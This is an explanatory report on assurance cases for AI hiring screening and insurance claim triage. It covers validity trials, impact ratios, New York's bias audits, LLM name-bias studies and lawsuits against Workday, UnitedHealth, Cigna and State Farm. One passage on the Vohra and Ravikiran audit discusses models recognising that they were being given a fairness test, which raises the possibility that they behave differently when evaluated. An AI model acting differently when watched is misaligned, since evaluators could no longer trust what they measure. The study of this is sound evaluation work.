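Six types of argument connect claims to evidence. A demonstrative argument shows that several safeguards together meet the safety criteria, and a comparative argument measures the system against a baseline. A risk-based argument shows that the estimated risk is below a limit, or that the developers followed a recognised framework for managing risk. A causal argument explains how the system could fail and how its design or a repair prevents this. A capability-oriented argument shows that the limits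 on the system's capabilities hold, and a normative argument relies on accepted standards. The evidence may come from tests, comparisons with a baseline, statistical models of risk, expert judgement, mathematical proof, records of real use or studies of a model's inner workings.

These types overlap, and Lee and colleagues do not intend them as strict categories. Distinguishing them is useful because each type of argument has its own weak point. A comparison is worth little if the baseline is bad, and a causal argument fails if the developers have found the wrong cause.

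The framework also includes four patterns, which combine claims, arguments and evidence for common problems. The claims in the right-hand column are invented.

| Pattern | Problem | What an employer might claim |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Nobody can list every hazard in advance | Testers keep looking for new faults, and the error rate after repairs is below the limit |
| Marginal risk without ground truth | There is no agreed right answer | A recruiter and the software disagree no more often than two recruiters do |
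| Continuous evolution | The system keeps changing | The updated software misses no more capable applicants than the old version did |
| Threshold comparator | Several limits apply and may conflict | The software meets its limits on missed applicants and on group differences, and the case explains which comes first |

Lee and colleagues used the marginal-risk pattern for the government tender system described earlier. Their claim was that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. They chose a comparative argument as the main support and added a risk-based argument with a numerical limit. They defined marginal risk as the difference between the two processes:

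marginal risk = risk with a human and the AI − risk with two humans

Risk here has nine dimensions, including fairness, privacy and cost, but the only published results are the inconsistency rates given earlier. The trial also measured fairness and the quality of the reviewers' justifications, but Lee and colleagues give no numbers for either. Their conclusion that the process is safe to adopt therefore goes further than their published evidence, which better supports the claim that the two processes are about equally consistent. The system also judges companies' bids, not individuals. An employer could use the same form of argument, but the results don't show how a model treats applicants with a career break or a foreign name.

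### Trying the methods on hiring and staffing

*E-LENS* includes a test on an AI system that shortlists job applicants. The requirements include freedom from gender bias and transparency about how the system makes decisions. The supplier answers a series of questions, some in writing and some with calculations, such as measures of fairness in the data and the model. An ethics validator comments on each answer, and the question turns from red to green once the validator is satisfied. A regulator also checks the answers, and the platform then produces a report.

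The account includes no employer's name or measured results, so it illustrates the workflow but doesn't show whether the shortlists were fair. Applicants also have little say, because the method collects requirements from "users", meaning people who rely on the system's output, who here would be recruiters. Applicants could look at the case only as members of the public.

The Austrian project fAIr by design produced more informative results. Its researchers worked with three development teams, and Hauer describes one case in detail, that of rotable, a firm whose software assigns trainee doctors to hospitals and departments. In interviews, the people involved described fairness as much more than the absence of discrimination. Students also wanted the planners to consider their preferences, tell them early about their next placement and let everyone finish training in roughly the same time.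 A team that started from a list of statistical measures would probably have missed most of this.

Seven people built the case, including Hauer as facilitator and two consultants who represented the people directly affected. It grew to about 70 sub-claims and 80 required items of evidence, about 30 of them distinct. The team could not yet provide half of the evidence, because the software lacked the necessary functions, such as a way for students to comment on their plans. About a quarter consisted of things nobody had originally planned for the system to provide, such as statistics for students. The team marked the gaps in colour to guide the developers, and rotable planned to revise the case every three months. The details are confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether the argument is sound. But the gaps suggest that writing a case during development can expose missing functions while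 there is still time to add them.

Reisinger and Wazir, in *Integrating Fairness in AI Development*, draw lessons from all three teams. They recommend including "challengers", people with or without technical training who point out anything unclear that could lead to unfairness. They also recommend settling at the start what the client means by fairness, which tests are feasible and who might run them, what data and skills the tests need, and what to do if the system misses a threshold. Some companies may struggle to learn enough about data quality and testing. Reisinger and Wazir worked only with small companies, start-ups and cultural or non-profit organisations, and note that larger organisations may face other difficulties, so a big bank or insurer should be cautious about relying on their experience. They give no figures on whether any of the three systems became fairer.

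### How the methods compare

| Method | Who takes part | What it produces | What researchers have tried it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer and colleagues | Developers, testers, lawyers, ethicists and members of affected groups | Tests with thresholds, and an argument that passing them is enough | A hypothetical job-application system |
| Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance | Developers and affected people | Claims and evidence for each stage of a project | A worked example about diabetes software |
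| Sabuncuoglu and colleagues | A team with varied expertise, helped by monitoring software | Claims linked to evidence that the team can update | A published language model and public news data |
| Lee and colleagues | Developers, with regulators or auditors as checkers | A case built from standard types and patterns | A pilot tender system, with synthetic bids |
| *E-LENS* | Suppliers, ethics validators and regulators | Requirements, checked answers and a report | A shortlisting system, without published results |
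| fAIr by design | Developers, social scientists, data scientists and legal experts | A case that also shows which evidence is missing | Three development teams |

The methods differ most in the role they give affected people. Hauer and colleagues and the Turing Institute want affected people to help define what counts as unfair. *E-LENS* and Lee and colleagues emphasize outside checks more. An employer would probably do best to use both, because applicants know about harms that developers overlook, and an independent validator has less reason than the employer to accept a weak answer.

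The principles-based pattern and the BIG argument could sit above any of these methods, since they deal mainly with what the case should claim. The choice between the methods has to rest largely on how sensible they seem, because none of these publications reports what happened to applicants, borrowers or claimants after a system went live, or compares a team that used a method with a similar team that did not. Hauer, writing about test-driven development, gives a practical reason for the lack of such comparisons: it isn't economical to build the same product twice to see which version turns out better.

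## What evidence would justify AI screening of job applicants?

No published case gives measured results for people who applied for jobs, so this section returns to the invented employer that ranks CVs for warehouse supervisor jobs, now with depots in New York. Each year 3,000 people apply and recruiters interview 600. A language model scores every CV against the job advert, and recruiters read the CVs in order, starting with the highest score. The top claim is that version 3 of the software is acceptable for helping to choose whom to interview for these jobs at these depots. Four smaller claims support it.

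| Claim | Main evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The score predicts job performance | A trial in which the employer hires without seeing the scores, then compares them with performance | Managers' prejudices may have shaped the performance ratings |
| The software treats groups acceptably | Interview rates by sex, ethnicity and age, and tests with altered CVs | Equal interview rates can hide a group whose capable applicants miss out more often |
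| It works for disabled applicants | Trials with disabled people, and altered CVs that mention sick leave or treatment | Too few applicants disclose a disability for the figures to reveal a problem |
| Recruiters use it as intended | Logs of the CVs that recruiters open, and a random sample of low-ranked CVs that they must read | Recruiters may treat a low rank as a rejection |

The employer needs all four claims. Choosing applicants at random would give every group the same chance of an interview but would predict nothing about them. A score could work well for most applicants but fail for those who had taken sick leave. Even if the first three claims were true of the software, recruiters could use it in a way that nobody had tested. The case is therefore broader than Hauer and colleagues' job-application example, which dealt only with fairness.

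### Does the score predict performance?

Validity evidence shows that people with higher scores go on to do the job better. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, which is 0 if score and performance are unrelated and 1 if they rise exactly in step.

In the employer's trial, the software scores every applicant, but recruiters and managers never see the scores. A year later the employer has 200 new supervisors. Suppose 62 of the 100 with the higher scores meet their targets, and 45 of the 100 with the lower scores do. The correlation between being in the higher-scoring half and meeting targets is about 0.17. That supports using the score to decide which CVs recruiters read first. It would hardly support rejecting anyone on the score alone, since nearly half of the low scorers met their targets.

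Hiding the scores from recruiters is important. If recruiters had used them, the employer would have hired few low scorers to compare with high scorers. The trial still can't show how the applicants recruiters rejected would have performed.

The choice of performance measure can undermine the result. If managers rate older supervisors lower out of prejudice, software that rejects older applicants will appear to predict performance. The more closely it copies that prejudice, the more valid it will look. The employer could instead measure performance by late shipments or staff turnover, and compare supervisors within the same depot.

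Sellers of screening software may offer evidence that is easier to gather, such as evidence that high-scoring CVs closely match the job advert. This is useful only if the advert lists the skills that good supervisors have. Agreement with recruiters' past choices is even weaker evidence, because the software may have learned to imitate their mistakes.

### Field experiments on AI interviews

The best evidence for AI in hiring concerns interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel at a firm that received 70,884 applications. The experiment randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or to the AI. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews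 and decided whom to hire.

In Jabarian and Henkel's 2025 working paper, AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers than human interviews, 18 per cent more people starting work and 17 per cent more people still in the job a month later, measured across all applicants. Because starts and one-month retention rose by almost the same proportion, people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for the month as people hired after a human one. The AI interviews therefore helped the firm find more people to hire without a visible loss in retention, but the results don't show that these were better workers, and a month is a short period over which to judge retention.

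The experiment also doesn't justify letting software score the answers, because people scored them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* points out that a fluent AI interview can still include irrelevant questions or reward a way of speaking that has nothing to do with the job.

*Better Together* (2025) comes closer to the warehouse employer's problem, because its researchers varied what recruiters could see. They advertised four technical jobs on LinkedIn, and 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly split those 1,108 into two groups and showed recruiters the AI's reports for only one group. The hiring managers who held the later interviews saw a CV but no AI report, and didn't know which group a candidate came from, so a flattering report couldn't influence the judgments used to test its value.

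The paper's first version reported a larger trial, with about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job. Among candidates who reached the final human interview, 53 per cent of those who came through an AI interview passed, compared with 29 per cent of those recruiters chose from CVs. The difference is large, but passing an interview doesn't show that someone will do the job well. An employer would also want to know who drops out. In the LinkedIn trial, only about a quarter of applicants completed the AI interview, and the comparison excludes everyone else.

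### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Even a valid score can leave one group with far fewer interviews. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 American federal guidelines, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The rule does not account for how many people applied, as the example of two invented employers shows.

| | Large employer | Small employer |
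|---|---|---|
| Group A interviewed | 1,800 of 6,000 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Group B interviewed | 1,000 of 4,000 (25%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Four-fifths rule | Passes | Fails |
| *z* | 5.5 | 1.1 |

The last row measures how easily chance could explain the gap. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two interview rates, *p* for the rate among all applicants, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the numbers who applied:

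*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Statisticians usually start to doubt that chance explains a gap when *z* exceeds about 2. If the large employer's process treated both groups alike, a gap this big would appear less than once in ten million times. At the small employer, it would appear about one time in four, and two more interviews for group B would turn the fail into a pass.

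The large employer passes the rule, even though group B's lower interview rate is almost certainly not due to chance. If group B had been interviewed at the same rate as group A, 200 more of its members would have had an interview. The small employer fails, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its ratio runs from about 0.32 to 1.38, so its data are compatible with anything from severe discrimination to an advantage for group B. A good case would report the ratio, the interval and the number of people affected.

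None of these figures shows whether the software overlooks capable people. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men, interview rates can be equal even though the software overlooks more capable women than capable men. The warehouse employer can check for this in its random sample. Suppose recruiters who don't know the ranks read 240 of the 2,400 CVs that didn't lead to an interview, and would have interviewed 24 of those applicants. That suggests the employer misses about 240 candidates a year. If 16 of the 24 are women and half of all applicants are women, the employer has a reason to investigate, although 24 people are too few to prove a bias.

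### What New York's bias audits measure

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on automated scores in hiring must have had an independent bias audit within the past year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by ethnicity and for combinations such as Hispanic women. For software that produces scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, even if the employer uses a different cutoff. The warehouse employer interviews only the top fifth of applicants, so it could publish a good ratio even if most of the people it interviewed were men.

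The law sets no minimum ratio, and it doesn't require figures on age or disability or evidence that the score predicts performance. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same software, which can hide bias that runs in opposite directions at different employers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to each of two employers. One interviews 40 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women, and the other does the reverse. The pooled impact ratio is 1.0, but the ratio at each employer is 0.5. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford research in which hiring software could pass an overall audit and still systematically screen people out.

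Many employers publish neither an audit of AI screening software nor a notice telling applicants about it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the remaining employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it.

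The city has done little to find out. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but only if someone detects the violation. The city's consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one that had failed to comply. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies for an audit published in December 2025 and found at least 17 possible failures. If an employer hasn't published an audit report, that is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't use such software, and a published report would cover only part of the warehouse employer's second claim.

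### Audits of language models that read CVs

Researchers have tested many language models with CVs that are identical except for signs of the applicant's identity. The method comes from experiments on human recruiters. In one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to the review of earlier work in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

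Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favoured white names, seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the rest showed small gaps or none. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

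*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested newer models on decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied the names on 12 basic profiles in each field. They found no significant gap between groups after correcting for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56 per cent of applicants, and the gap between groups was 0.2 percentage points.

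A model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, the models said it was a fairness test 89 per cent of the time. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models volunteered that explanation only 2 per cent of the time, and the rankings still showed no significant gap. This makes the good result more convincing, at least for names and for these five models.

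The order of the applications had an effect about as large as any linked to the names. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four. An employer that has a model compare several CVs at once should therefore shuffle them and repeat the comparison.

Names are also only one sign of identity. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, changing the names, titles, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words but not the work history, education or skills. They then asked five mostly older models to suggest a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. Part of the gap came from the wording, since the men's CVs contained words like "decisive" and the women's contained words like "empathetic". On 300 CVs with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four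 models when they were told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when told to act as a senior one. A model that selects slightly more women for interview may therefore still suggest paying them less, so an employer has to test whichever output it plans to use.

Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic details produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias didn't prevent this. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that six models gave women lower scores when job adverts used assertive, stereotypically masculine language, but much of the effect came from stating the applicant's group outright, which few CVs do.

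The warehouse employer can reasonably conclude that large gaps based on names are not inevitable, and that some current models show none that researchers can detect. But it can't assume this of its own software, so it would need to run altered versions of real CVs through version 3, using its own instructions and adverts, and repeat the test when any of these change. A perfect result would show that the software treats matching CVs alike, but it wouldn't show that the software can recognise a good supervisor.

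### Disabled applicants

Impact ratios are least useful for disability. Suppose 60 of the employer's 3,000 applicants disclose a disability and 6 of them get an interview, compared with 594 of the other 2,940. Applicants who disclosed a disability are interviewed at about half the rate of the others, 10 per cent against 20, yet *z* is only about 1.96, so chance remains a possible explanation. The 60 would also have very different conditions, and other disabled applicants would not have disclosed theirs.

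The employer therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on large numbers. It could add a year of medical leave to otherwise identical CVs and see whether the scores fall. This is worth checking because, in a 2024 experiment that Keita and colleagues cite, GPT-4 ranked a CV lower when it mentioned disability-related awards. The employer could also pay people who use screen readers to complete the application, and let applicants go to a human recruiter without penalty.

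Returning to human recruiters wouldn't remove discrimination. Keita and colleagues report that a review of experiments published between 2005 and 2020 found that employers discriminated against disabled candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. A limit on discrimination by AI screening would be far too lenient if it were based only on employers' past record.

### Do recruiters use it as intended?

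The employer's tests support using the ranking to decide which applications recruiters read first. If recruiters stop after the first 600, the ranking automatically rejects everyone else. Rejection without human review is a realistic worry. Sellers reports a survey by MyPerfectResume, a CV-writing service, in which 73 per cent of employers used AI in hiring decisions, and half said their software rejected up to 50 per cent of applications before anyone read them.

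The employer's logs would show how far down the software's ranked list recruiters go and how often they interview someone with a low score. If they almost never interview low scorers, the employer should treat the software as the decision-maker and demand much stronger evidence of validity. Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a system's errors also help show whether recruiters make the decisions, but the employer can check its own logs in an afternoon.

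### *Mobley v. Workday* and the vendor's evidence

Most employers buy their screening software, so much of the evidence has to come from the vendor. An American lawsuit shows how hard that evidence can be to obtain. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. His CV names Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

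One disputed Workday feature compares the skills in an application with those in the advert and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley argues that Workday's tools disadvantage applicants because of race, age and disability, whether or not anyone intended it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) states that plaintiffs making such a claim must prove a significant disparity, the specific practice involved and a causal link between them. The order also allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

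On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, even from people who live and apply for jobs elsewhere, because it allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also let a claim proceed that the software can infer illness from medical leave or patterns of treatment (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*), but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. She did not decide whether the software discriminates. Workday calls the claims false and says that it looks only at qualifications and tests its products rigorously (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026).

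The plaintiffs had already failed to get those tests. On 29 May another judge in the case, Laurel Beeler, held that lawyer-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler decided this didn't oblige it to hand over the data. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to arrange their bias tests the same way.

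That may be sound legal advice, but following it makes the results useless in an assurance case, because an employer that can read only the fact sheet knows that the vendor ran a test but not what the results were. A vendor that wants customers to rely on its evidence would have to run separate tests that it is willing to show them.

Beeler also found that Workday didn't control its customers' applicant data, because its contracts leave ownership with the employers. So the vendor knows how the software works, but the employers know who applied and whom they rejected. The data may not include applicants' group membership at all. In an earlier discovery dispute, recorded in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Workday said it had no such information for the data it used to evaluate bias. A tester would then have to guess people's groups,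 perhaps from their names, before calculating an impact ratio.

In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal early against her ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, and in September the plaintiffs asked her to certify the wider lawsuit as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence that the tools scored most of the 15,000 people, that the plaintiffs' expert had no age data to analyse, and that each of its more than 11,500 customers chooses which features to switch on and how to set them up. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

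If Workday is right that every customer's configuration is different, Workday's general tests are also weaker evidence about any one employer. The warehouse employer would have to test its own configuration on its own applicants, and should make sure it can do so before it buys. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) recommends negotiating a contractual right to applicant data, scores and the results of any bias tests. Without those, the employer could still check how its recruiters use the ranking, but it could not support the other three claims.

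## What evidence would justify AI triage of insurance claims?

An insurer has an advantage over the warehouse employer, because it keeps a record of every claim it pays, delays or refuses. But it often doesn't know whether the claims it never investigated were honest, or whether the refusals that nobody contested were right. An assurance case for software that sorts claims has to fill those gaps. As an illustration, this section sketches a case for an invented American home insurer.

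### Four tasks called triage

| Task | What the software chooses | How it can harm an honest claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Fast payment | Which simple claims to pay without an adjuster | The automatic offer is too low, or the claim misses the fast route |
| Routing | Which specialist handles a complex claim | The claim reaches the wrong desk and has to start again |
| Fraud flagging | Which claims investigators examine before payment | The claimant faces weeks of delay, extra paperwork or a wrongful refusal |
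| Predicting care | How many days of treatment a patient should need | Payment stops before the patient has recovered |

One tool can do several triage tasks, such as routing claims and flagging possible fraud. In *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a lawsuit brought by two Black homeowners, the court limited the first exchange of evidence to tools that separate "potentially fraudulent or complex claims" from straightforward ones, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Such a tool could put a family with a complicated but honest claim in the same slow queue as a suspected fraudster. An insurer that describes the tool's task as "routing" therefore still needs the evidence required for fraud flagging.

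### Delay without denial

Counting only refused claims would miss some harm, because claimants can lose heavily even when the insurer eventually pays. The New York Times' *Where State Farm Sees 'a Lot of Fraud,' Black Customers See Discrimination* (2023) describes a Black property owner, Mr. Williams, who said a State Farm adjuster had told him there was a lot of fraud in his area. State Farm eventually paid a small fraction of his claim, but by then his expenses had mounted, and he sold his buildings to pay his bills.

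Delay can be worse for patients. If an insurer stops paying for a nursing home while a doctor still wants the patient to stay, the patient must leave or pay for the stay themselves. Patients who pay can get their money back if they win an appeal months later, but those who leave will already have missed weeks of therapy.

### A fraud example

Suppose the home insurer receives 100,000 claims in a year and 2 per cent are fraudulent. Its software flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones.

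| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

About three in four of the 6,500 flagged claimants, or 4,900 people, are honest. The software is still useful, because investigators who picked 6,500 claims at random would find only about 130 frauds. A flag therefore justifies a closer look but falls far short of justifying a refusal, and the case for AI triage depends largely on what happens to the honest people it flags.

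The insurer's assurance case first needs a claim about delay. Suppose the insurer settles unflagged claims in 10 days and flagged ones in 45. The average over all claims is 12.3 days, which doesn't show that 4,900 honest people wait an extra five weeks. A better claim would be: "Of the honest claimants whom the software flags, 95 in 100 wait no more than 10 days longer than they otherwise would." Faster investigations may help more than better software. Cutting the false positive rate from 5 to 4 per cent would save honest claimants about 34,000 days of waiting, while cutting the extra wait from 35 days to 10 would save about 122,000. The insurer must also count people who give up. If flagged claimants withdraw more often, some will be honest people who couldn't find a receipt, so the insurer shouldn't treat them all as deterred fraudsters.

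The second claim is that a flag does not make investigators refuse claims they would otherwise pay. If they wrongly refuse 4 per cent of the honest people flagged, 196 people lose their payouts. To test this, the insurer could give a second team a mixture of flagged and unflagged files with the scores removed, and see how often that team would refuse the same claims.

The third claim concerns differences between groups. Suppose 20,000 of the 98,000 honest claims come from Black homeowners, and the software flags 2,400 of those and 2,500 of the other 78,000. The overall false positive rate is still 5 per cent, but the rate is 12 per cent for Black homeowners and about 3 per cent for everyone else. As with job applicants, the insurer may not know claimants' race. Investigators also decide which claims count as honest, so bias against Black homeowners in their decisions makes the software look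 fairer. If they wrongly label 400 of the flagged honest claims from Black homeowners as fraudulent, the measured rate for that group drops from 12 to about 10 per cent.

Finally, the insurer has to show that the software catches enough fraud to be worth the delays. It can't calculate the 80 per cent catch rate from flagged claims alone, since nobody looks for fraud in the rest. It could pay a random 1,000 unflagged claims as usual and investigate them afterwards, which would delay nobody. It would expect to find about four frauds. Because that number is so small, finding exactly four would be compatible with a catch rate anywhere from about 63 to 94 per cent.

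### What appeals show

When few people appeal, a low number of successful appeals does not reliably show that an insurer's refusals are sound, nor does a high success rate reliably show that they are unsound.

The best-known example is the "90% error rate" of nH Predict, software from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how much care patients need after leaving hospital. The figure comes from the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), in which the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs allege that over 90 per cent of denials are reversed through internal appeals or before administrative judges. The former insurance executive Wendell Potter explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that this is a share of only the denials that people challenged.

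The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. That figure comes from a study of 2021 plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, but the lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to America's public insurance for older people, so the two figures can't simply be combined.

Even if both figures were right for nH Predict, they would leave its error rate almost completely open. Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal, *r* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every appeal reaches the right answer:

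share of all denials that were wrong = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

If *a* is 0.2 per cent and *r* is 90 per cent, the result could be anything from 0.18 per cent, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 99.98 per cent, if all of them were wrong.

Potter gives more suitable figures for 2023, when Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of those denials and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. Insurers or reviewers reversed roughly 300,000 denials, nearly a tenth of the total. That is a serious number, but it covers all these insurers, whether or not they used AI. The true share of wrong denials could also be far higher.

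People who appeal also differ from people who don't. Those with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the success rate would exaggerate the problem. But very ill patients may be the least able to appeal and the most in need of care, which would make the success rate understate it. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, so the original decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

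The insurer can avoid this problem by drawing a random sample from all denials, including payments that stopped early, whether or not anyone appealed. Outside clinicians would judge each one from the records available at the time, without seeing the software's prediction or the original decision. If they found 80 wrong denials in a sample of 400, the insurer could estimate an error rate of 20 per cent, give or take about 4 percentage points. It should add cases from small groups, and pay the people it had wrongly refused. A matching sample of approvals would show how often the insurer pays for care its own rules don't cover.

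Some closed claims already get independent review after disputes. Under a settlement in Oklahoma, State Farm customers may be eligible for independent review of roof claims that the company closed without payment, according to Insurance Journal's *State Farm's $47.86M Oklahoma Settlement May Include Partially Paid Claims* (2026). Such a review can reach people who never appealed, but estimating an error rate would still require a random sample.

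### nH Predict

According to the complaint, nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to predict the length of stay and discharge date. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

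The plaintiffs allege that managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and disciplined those who didn't. On a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours, which would leave almost no room for clinical judgement. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that UnitedHealth has said it uses the tool only as a guide. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations about the tool and the target. It also objects that the 90 per cent figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market, not just the company's own plans.

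A target like the alleged one would also make the evidence for the software's accuracy unreliable. Suppose nH Predict gives a patient 17 days when she needs 30. If payment stops on day 17 and she goes home, the records show a 17-day stay, which matches the prediction exactly. An insurer would need to test the software on patients whose doctors set the length of stay without using the predictions. It should also check how many patients return to hospital or can't look after themselves three months later.

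No court has decided whether UnitedHealth's AI tool wrongly denied care. On 13 February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs pursue breach of contract and breach of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over a broad set of documents (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). The reason is that plan materials said clinicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that the company broke this promise (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). A verdict could therefore settle who made the decisions without establishing how often those decisions were wrong.

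On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps (*Minute Entry*, 2026). UnitedHealth said three days later that the court had not certified a class. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

A US Senate committee has gone further than the courts. According to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, it found that claims software had contributed to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays. But a rise in denials doesn't show how many were wrong.

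### PxDx

Patients allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to reject over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Radiology Business. At that rate, reviewing all 300,000 would take about 100 hours. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In an earlier statement, quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company called the lawsuit baseless and said that only a small subset of services go through PxDx.

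If the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctors can't have read the files. The denials might still have been correct, for instance if a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis. Cigna would need evidence that each rule matches the plan's terms and that the diagnosis codes are accurate. Even if the error rate were low, it would need separate evidence that its doctors did whatever individual review the law requires.

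In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd narrowed the case, accepting that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Two plaintiffs remain. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (Dababneh, Rentsch and Cigna, 2026), filed in August, proposes that the plaintiffs ask for class certification by 29 October 2026 and that written arguments continue until March 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. No trial has yet tested the 1.2-second figure or the accuracy of the denials.

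### State Farm

Homeowners suing State Farm allege that its algorithms disproportionately delay Black customers' claims (NPR Illinois, *State Farm accused of covert racial discrimination in claims processing*, 2022). A 2021 YouGov survey of roughly 800 Black and white State Farm customers found significant racial disparities in how long payment took, how much paperwork claimants had to provide and how often they had to deal with the company's representatives (summarised in Bailey, *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*). The survey is useful because it measures the burden on people the insurer paid, but it can't show whether software, adjusters or differences between the claims caused the disparities.

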